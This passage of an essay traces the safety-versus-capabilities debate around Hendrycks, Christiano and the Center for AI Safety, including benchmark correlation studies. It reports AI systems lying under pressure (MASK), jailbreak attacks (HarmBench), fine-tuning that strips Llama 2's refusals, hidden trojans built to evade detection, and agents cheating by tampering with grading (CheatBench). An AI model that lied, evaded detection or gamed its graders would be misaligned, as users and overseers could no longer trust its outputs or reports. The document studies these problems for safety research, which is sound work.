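Some researchers argue that they need more capable models to study certain long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that researchers can already work on plenty of important, neglected problems, whereas capabilities research is obviously not neglected. Safety researchers can let others build stronger models and study them afterwards. This assumes that they will get access to the models and have enough time between a dangerous ability appearing and someone misusing it.

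Another argument is that a team with good motives should race ahead and build strong AI before its rivals. The paper calls it "highly dubious" that any team could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. Even if one could, putting the extra resources into safety research might reduce risk more.

### How much acceleration to accept

Hendrycks debated these questions in January 2023 with Paul Christiano, another co-author of InstructGPT, who had done early work on learning from human feedback. They were commenting on a LessWrong post, *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called capabilities and alignment "almost the same thing". Christiano disagreed that making AI smarter makes it safer, because what matters is how safe systems are by the time they reach a given level of capability. But he also thought researchers shouldn't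 avoid all safety work that has capabilities externalities, because they would give up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays.

Hendrycks replied that a better safety-capabilities ratio is the underlying goal, but that "minimal externalities" is a better rule to follow in practice. Researchers are uncertain about the effects of their work, they face competition, and they are prone to motivated reasoning. Christiano preferred a subtraction:

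value of a project = safety progress − X × acceleration of AI

Here X is the amount of safety progress that would make up for one unit of acceleration. Christiano compared a project that yields 1 unit of safety and 0 of capability with one that yields 10 and 1. The ratio of safety to capability is higher for the first project, because 1/0 is unlimited and 10/1 is 10. Subtracting X times capability from safety gives the first project a value of 1 and the second a value of 10 − X, so the second is better whenever X is below 9.

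The two rules are closer if the ratio describes the whole field instead of a single project. If the field has S units of safety and C of capability, a small project that adds s and c improves the ratio S/C whenever

s − (S/C) × c > 0

This is Christiano's formula with X equal to the field's current ratio. The remaining dispute is over how large X should be and whether to trust researchers to weigh it up for their own projects. Neither gave a figure for X.

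Christiano estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about externalities, they would speed up overall AI progress by less than 1%. At 1%, a development ten years away would arrive about five weeks early. He called this a rough argument that the facts of a particular case could overturn. Another commenter thought that safety researchers had produced some of the field's most valuable ideas, including Christiano's work on human feedback. Christiano replied that people concerned with safety had accelerated AI mostly by deliberately advancing capabilities, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3, and much less through side effects of safety research.

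Christiano and Hendrycks also disagreed about what counts as an externality. Christiano pointed out that unreliability keeps companies from using AI for many purposes, so any robustness research that works will make AI products more valuable. Hendrycks replied that commercial value is different from general capability. For example, adversarial robustness methods lower ImageNet accuracy, even if they make a product easier to sell. He accepted that companies might release safer systems sooner, but thought this effect was very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities.

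That reply is hard to reconcile with his complaint about InstructGPT. He argued that it had sped up ChatGPT's arrival, which made Google more competitive and drew billions of dollars into AI, and he considered these commercial effects large. Christiano attributed the excitement about ChatGPT mainly to how OpenAI released it, and noted that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant much earlier and used it for research without publicity.

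### Which safety benchmarks track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), a team that included Hendrycks and Mazeika, ran a large empirical test in *Safetywashing*, a paper with the same title as Scholl's post. They compared many finished models to see whether the more capable ones also scored better on safety benchmarks. On benchmarks where they did, a company can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety.

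Their main results cover 26 chat models, which developers had trained to follow instructions. The team collected each model's scores on twelve capabilities benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, mathematics and common sense, and put the scores on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. If B is the table of scores, with a row for each model, and PC₁ is the list of weights, then

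capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. Finally, the team calculated the Spearman correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, so 100% means they are in the same order and −100% means they are in reverse order. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

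| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Questions for experiments on scalable oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Questions for experiments on scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
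| Ethical behaviour in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Social bias | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Social bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Older attacks on language models | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Jailbreaks found by an optimiser | GCG | −28.4% |
| Naturally difficult images | ImageNet-A | 97.9%, with ImageNet accuracy |
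| Small deliberate changes to images | PGD | −41.8%, with ImageNet accuracy |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the team treated anything below 40% as low. Around half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability, including two from earlier papers led by Hendrycks, ETHICS and ImageNet-A. On WMDP, the more capable models also knew more that could help someone make a weapon, which shows why model C's progress is ambiguous.

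The TruthfulQA result supports the 2022 paper's warning that work on truthfulness may just be work on accuracy. The results on human preferences support only half of the argument about preference learning. They suggest that users prefer smarter models, but they don't show that training on users' preferences makes a model smarter. To show that, researchers would have to test the same model before and after that training.

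For calibration, the choice of formula decided the result. The Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, has two parts:

Brier score = E[(a − c)²] + E[a(1 − a)]

Here c is the model's confidence in an answer, a is how often it is right at that confidence, and E means the average over its answers. Only the first part measures calibration. A model that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time, but their Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.24. Across the chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for the square root of the first part alone.

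The Brier score may still be a fair way to compare calibration methods on a single model. Ren, Basart and colleagues doubt that researchers would keep to a single model once a benchmark became popular, because they could get higher scores by switching models. They recommend designing benchmarks on which greater capability alone cannot raise scores, and reporting every new benchmark's correlation with general capabilities.

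A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's online summary, objected that the correlations depend on which models companies happened to build. Newer models may be more capable and also have had more safety training, which would produce a correlation even if capability didn't improve safety. If developers began removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the WMDP correlation could become positive. Researchers could also lower a correlation by selecting models with extra safety training. One of the paper's authors agreed that the figures depend on the choice of models and capabilities benchmarks, and did not claim they would hold for later models. The author defended the figures as a practical first step towards finding the safety problems that scale won't solve, and thought the method made most sense for models trained in similar ways.

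The sample is also small. If the 26 chat models were an independent random sample, a rough 95% interval for the correlation would run from 60% to 90% for TruthfulQA and from −10% to 60% for CrowS-Pairs. The high correlations are therefore more reliable than the low ones.

### Honesty without accuracy

CAIS and the data company Scale AI then built MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, *The MASK Benchmark*, 2025). Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The testers ask the model about the fact three times in a neutral way to find out what it believes. Separately, they give it a task that pressures it to state something false. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), a later paper that uses MASK, lists six kinds of pressure, including requests to invent statistics and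 to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods.

The model lies when its statement under pressure differs from its belief, and it is inaccurate when its belief differs from the truth. Another language model extracts the statement and the belief from the answers, and its judgments about whether the model lied agreed with human labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150.

Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but less honest (correlations of 87.3% and −59.9%).

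The negative figure may exaggerate the decline. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model gets full credit when it evades the question or has no consistent belief. Smaller models have learned fewer facts, so they have fewer beliefs to contradict. Even so, MASK shows that a model can be more accurate without being more honest, as the 2022 paper had argued.

### Newer models, unstable correlations

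Later studies have also found that capability is a poor guide to safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 (10% on the scale above) between models' safety and their ratings on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. *PropensityBench* uses these ratings to measure general capability, whereas *Safetywashing* had listed them as an alignment benchmark.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Attacks succeeded less often where a model scored higher on a general knowledge test, with a correlation of −0.47. The paper then removed the average differences between models and between languages, and the correlation was −0.03. Better general knowledge therefore doesn't explain why a particular model is safer in one language than in another.

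*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an audit of four safety benchmarks for AI agents, directly supports the commenter's point about sampling. One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The ability to recognise harmless records had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge on the first nine models, but only 0.16 on 20 models. Another R-Judge measure, which also gives credit for spotting unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge on those 20 models. Studies that test only a few models, or report a single measure, could therefore reach very different conclusions about R-Judge.

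The safety score can also be misleading. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores only because filters blocked the dangerous prompts before they reached the models. Such filters may protect the public, but the scores don't show how the models would have behaved without them. Wang and colleagues found a different flaw in R-Judge's headline score, which doesn't count correct verdicts of "harmless". A model that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. A researcher who trained a model to do this could pass both steps of the 2022 test, because the safety score would rise and general capabilities need not change.

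## Running a research programme on the two papers: the Center for AI Safety

Hendrycks was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote both papers, and neither lists CAIS as an affiliation. CAIS started in 2022 as a non-profit in San Francisco. In an early job advertisement, Oliver Z gave its mission as promoting "safety and x-risk in the broader ML community". CAIS hoped that most ML researchers would learn the arguments for risks from AI, and that a significant proportion would work on safety. Hendrycks had wanted much the same in 2021, but CAIS discussed existential risk openly, which "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" had not done.

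### Three principles

In a series of forum posts in 2022, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside explained the thinking behind this kind of programme. They called their approach Pragmatic AI Safety and meant it to complement existing safety research, which they thought had two main faults. Mathematical work on future systems had made little progress and was hard for large numbers of people to join. Safety teams that experimented on deep learning got faster results but often blurred the line between safety and capabilities.

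Hendrycks and Woodside's first principle was to follow the working habits of ML researchers, who break distant goals into small experimental problems, measure their progress and have to convince anonymous reviewers. The pair conceded that conferences and citations are flawed, but thought the field had the best record of solving technical problems in AI.

The second principle was to minimise capabilities externalities, mainly because of the programme's scale. A few safety researchers who speed up AI slightly may do little harm, but a programme that recruits thousands would multiply the effect. Christiano later estimated that even if a tenth of the field ignored externalities, it would speed up AI by less than 1%. Hendrycks's career shows why an average may mislead. As a young researcher, he spent one week on general capabilities to secure freedom in his later work, and in that week he created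 GELU, a formula for how artificial neurons respond to their input. The well-known language models BERT and GPT-3 later used it.

The third principle was to treat safety as a social problem as well as a technical one, for the reasons Hendrycks and Mazeika gave in the 2022 paper. Hendrycks and Woodside saw safety culture as a reason to involve the whole ML community, including researchers in China.

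### Recruiting researchers

The clearest break with the caution of 2021 was a workshop on the four research areas at NeurIPS 2022, announced by Dan H. The organisers believed it was the first workshop at a top ML conference to discuss existential risk explicitly. It offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for papers that adequately explained how their work related to existential risk. Entrants for the second prize had to engage with existing arguments, so a vague paragraph about helping humanity was not enough. But researchers who concluded that their project had no bearing on the risk had little reason to enter. The prize therefore rewarded people for finding a connection, which was Bird Concept's worry about the X-Risk Sheet.

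Two other contests that year were based almost directly on problems in the 2021 paper, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building*. At ECCV, a computer vision conference, researchers could win prizes for work on perceptible or unforeseen attacks, which the usual ε limit excludes. The Trojan Detection Competition at NeurIPS tested how hard it is to find hidden functionality designed to evade detection.

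CAIS later added courses, free computing and larger prizes. Most of the figures in this table come from two of its annual reviews, *AISN #28* (2023) and *AISN #45* (2024).

| Programme | Period | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Online groups for the ML Safety course | 2023 | About 100 people in two rounds |
| Second Trojan Detection Competition | 2023 | Over 125 teams and 3,400 submissions |
| Philosophy Fellowship | 2023 | A dozen philosophers, who wrote 21 papers in seven months |
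| Computing cluster | From February 2023 | About 350 researchers and 109 papers by the end of 2024 |
| Online course based on the CAIS textbook | 2024 | 240 participants |
| SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks | March 2024 to February 2025 | $250,000 for eight winners, from nearly 100 submissions |

The Compute Cluster run by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has the closest tie to the 2021 paper. CAIS refers applicants to that paper, or to the ML Safety course, for suitable topics. University researchers often cannot afford to run large models, so CAIS gave them free use of 256 A100 AI chips. Some of the resulting papers match the agenda closely, such as one on detecting Android malware and another that provides a dataset of vulnerable code. Another team used the cluster to show that a few hundred dollars' worth of training could make Meta's Llama 2 refuse fewer than 1% of harmful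 instructions.

These numbers are in the hundreds, far from a third of the ML field, and they don't show how many participants would have worked on safety anyway. The best evidence on that point is a 2023 survey of the cluster's users, in which 70% of the labs that replied told CAIS that their project would have been impossible at its current scope without the cluster. But people who receive free computing have a reason to praise it, and CAIS did not say how many labs failed to reply. *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* acknowledges the same difficulty in judging an early summer course, since students said they had got a lot out of it but the real test would be what they went on to do.

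Donors have also had a large say in which competitions ran and which new outsiders could use the cluster. Oliver Z told a forum user that one competition had lost its funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, paid for SafeBench, according to the announcement *USD250k in prizes*. By September 2025, CAIS accepted new outside applicants to the cluster only if they held a Schmidt Sciences grant for AI safety.

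### What CAIS chose to study

CAIS lists 25 technical papers dated since June 2022 on its research page, and labels eight of them "Robustness". The 2022 paper had rated adversarial robustness as one of the least neglected problems. The newest paper that CAIS labels "Anomaly Detection" is from 2019, although Hendrycks and Mazeika had given that problem the top mark for importance and rated it more neglected than robustness. The ratings therefore don't explain the choice of topics very well. Part of the explanation may be that chatbots created new robustness problems, which far fewer people had studied in 2022 than attacks on image classifiers.

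**Robustness.** By early 2024, researchers had published many automated ways to make chatbots misbehave, but had tested them in at least nine different ways. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, built a common test of 510 harmful behaviours. An attack's score against a model is

attack success rate = attempts that produce the harmful behaviour / all attempts

Changing only the length of the model's answers could move the attacks' success rate by up to 30%, which made earlier comparisons almost meaningless. The team fixed the length and tried 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. None of the attacks worked in every case, and no defence stopped them all. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones, so developers could not expect scale alone to solve the problem. According to CAIS, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes used HarmBench to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before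 its release.

CAIS also worked on "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when it starts to produce dangerous output. In a competition with cash prizes, contestants needed 20,000 attempts to defeat a model trained this way. That is a large improvement against people who type their attempts by hand, but a smaller one against attackers who can automate them.

**Monitoring.** Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, looked for signs of honesty and other traits in a model's internal activity. They gave the model pairs of prompts that differed in the trait, for example by telling it to be honest in one and to lie in the other. For each pair they recorded the activity, h⁺ and h⁻, and then found the direction v along which the differences h⁺ − h⁻ varied most. This direction has two uses:

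reading: score = h · v

control: h′ = h + αv

The first formula roughly measures how honest the model is being at a given moment. The second pushes the model towards honesty, or towards lying if α is negative.

Zou and colleagues raised a model's accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points. *Safetywashing* later found that TruthfulQA scores mostly track capability, but it compared different models. Zou and colleagues instead worked on the internal activity of an existing model, without giving it correct answers to learn from, so the gain may have come from bringing out knowledge the model already had. TruthfulQA scores alone can't show whether it did, but CAIS reports that representation engineering also improved honesty on MASK. By 2025 there was enough research on the method for a survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*.

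*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) took up the 2021 request to detect and remove dangerous abilities, specifically knowledge useful in biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, by CAIS's count in late 2024, and the paper also introduced a training method that lowers a model's score while preserving its general language ability. Hendrycks and Mazeika had asked for this kind of progress. The protection is less secure when a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone can retrain them. The cluster's Llama 2 project had already shown that retraining can undo a model's refusals. CAIS has since worked on safeguards that survive retraining.

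**Alignment.** *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether language models have consistent preferences or merely repeat opinions from their training data. The researchers ask a model to make many choices between outcomes, then look for a utility function U that fits them:

the model prefers x to y when U(x) > U(y)

If a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, no utility function can represent its preferences. The choices of more capable models fitted a utility function better. But a model that consistently pursues bad values may be more dangerous than one with no settled values, so the project also studies how to change a model's utilities, and not just its outward behaviour.

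CAIS returned to proxy gaming in September 2026 with CheatBench, which gives AI agents difficult assignments and an opportunity to cheat, such as by copying another agent's work or tampering with the grading. It covers ten categories, including mathematics and coding. The researchers identify cheating by examining what the agents do, which is sensible because Google's training run made a model's written reasoning a worse guide to its cheating.

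**Systemic safety.** *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) took up the 2021 proposal to test forecasting systems on past events. The researchers collected 6,707 questions from forecasting platforms and gave the models news articles from the period when each question was open. To keep later information out of training, they trained the models on questions that had closed before 11 May 2021 and tested them on later ones. The largest model that relied on news alone had a calibration error of 40%. A model that also learned from human forecasts had an error of 17%, compared with 8% for the human crowd. These results are for 2022 models, which were far weaker than today's.

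A more recent project, from May 2026, concerns political bias that readers can see only by comparing a model's answers. Each answer may seem neutral even when the model treats the two sides differently. CAIS trains models to treat both sides consistently.

The forecasting and representation engineering papers each include a completed X-Risk Sheet. Both come from Hendrycks's group, so they show that he followed his own advice, but not that other researchers adopted the sheet. The forecasting sheet, which Bird Concept had criticised, relies on a long chain of indirect effects, in which better decisions by leaders reduce conflict, and less conflict reduces the pressure to turn AI into a weapon. The paper's experiments test only the quality of the forecasts.

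### Benchmarks for general capability

CAIS says it does not pursue research that makes systems safer by improving their general capabilities. Yet it gives the label "Capability Benchmark" to three of the eight technical papers it lists for 2025: Humanity's Last Exam, EnigmaEval and the Remote Labor Index. Humanity's Last Exam collects very difficult questions from experts in many fields. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's.

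In its 2024 review, CAIS justified the exam by saying that AI systems had passed undergraduate level on existing tests and that people could not oversee them effectively without tracking their further progress. The Remote Labor Index shows how useful such tracking can be. The best agent scored 2.5% on it in October 2025, and thirteen months later Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A government that had based its employment policy on the first figure would have been badly out of date by then.

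Measuring a model does not make it more capable, so these benchmarks comply with the wording of the rule, but it is less certain that they comply with its purpose. CAIS advertised *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas* with a paraphrase of Lord Kelvin: "If you cannot measure it, you cannot improve it." If good benchmarks speed up safety research, good capability benchmarks should speed up capabilities research too. Anthropic's use of the index in a product launch suggests that developers already see a high score as a selling point. The rise in the score can't show whether the index contributed to it, because models were improving on many other tests over the same period.

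The best answer to this objection is neglectedness. Developers already have many capability benchmarks and strong commercial reasons to improve, so one more may change little, whereas a new safety benchmark could make a larger difference because there were few good ones. This argument is weaker for an unusually good capability benchmark, which is what CAIS set out to build. A developer might use the index only to check a finished model, or might train models on similar freelance work to raise the score, and CAIS can't control which. An honest X-Risk Sheet for the index would at least have to explain why the questions about general tasks and general goals should not be ticked.

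The same problem arises with dangerous abilities. Cybench won one of the first prizes in SafeBench, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. It tests how well AI agents perform in hacking exercises. Regulators need that information, but an agent that improves at the exercises also becomes more useful to an attacker.

### From machine learning to national security

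In the 2021 paper, Hendrycks and his coauthors kept to what ML researchers could do with their existing skills. CAIS went further in May 2023, 20 months later, when it published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of experts and public figures signed it.

A month later, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside published their four-part overview of catastrophic risks. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary, they recommend making developers legally liable for harm, restricting access to dangerous models and putting general-purpose AI under public control. They also recommend that companies appoint a chief risk officer and devote a large share of their research staff, for example 30%, to safety. Most of these measures are jobs for governments and executives. The recommendations follow from the third principle of Pragmatic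 AI Safety, since technical solutions achieve little if competition discourages companies from using them.

CAIS then began to campaign for laws. Its sister organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. CAIS credits the fund with helping to secure $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute.

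In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, treated advanced AI as a matter of national security. They proposed that states deter one another from destabilising AI projects, keep dangerous capabilities away from rogue actors, and use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces. The last proposal is hard to reconcile with the earlier papers, which counted competition among the main causes of unsafe AI. Deterrence might restrain the most dangerous projects, but a state that builds up its military with AI gives its rivals a reason to do the same.

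CAIS went further in this direction in June 2026, when it founded the Frontier Security Institute in Washington to help the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and Congress "acquire, govern, and utilize" advanced AI. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), also introduced a new president, Devin Kim, who had led work at the AI company xAI on the tools for refining its Grok models after their initial training. Kim therefore knows how developers work and may find it easier to persuade them. The institute's work on securing models fits the 2021 agenda's concern with cyberdefence. Its work helping armed forces adopt AI faster fits less clearly, because it could make military systems safer or hasten the weaponisation that Hendrycks and Mazeika had put first on their list of hazards.
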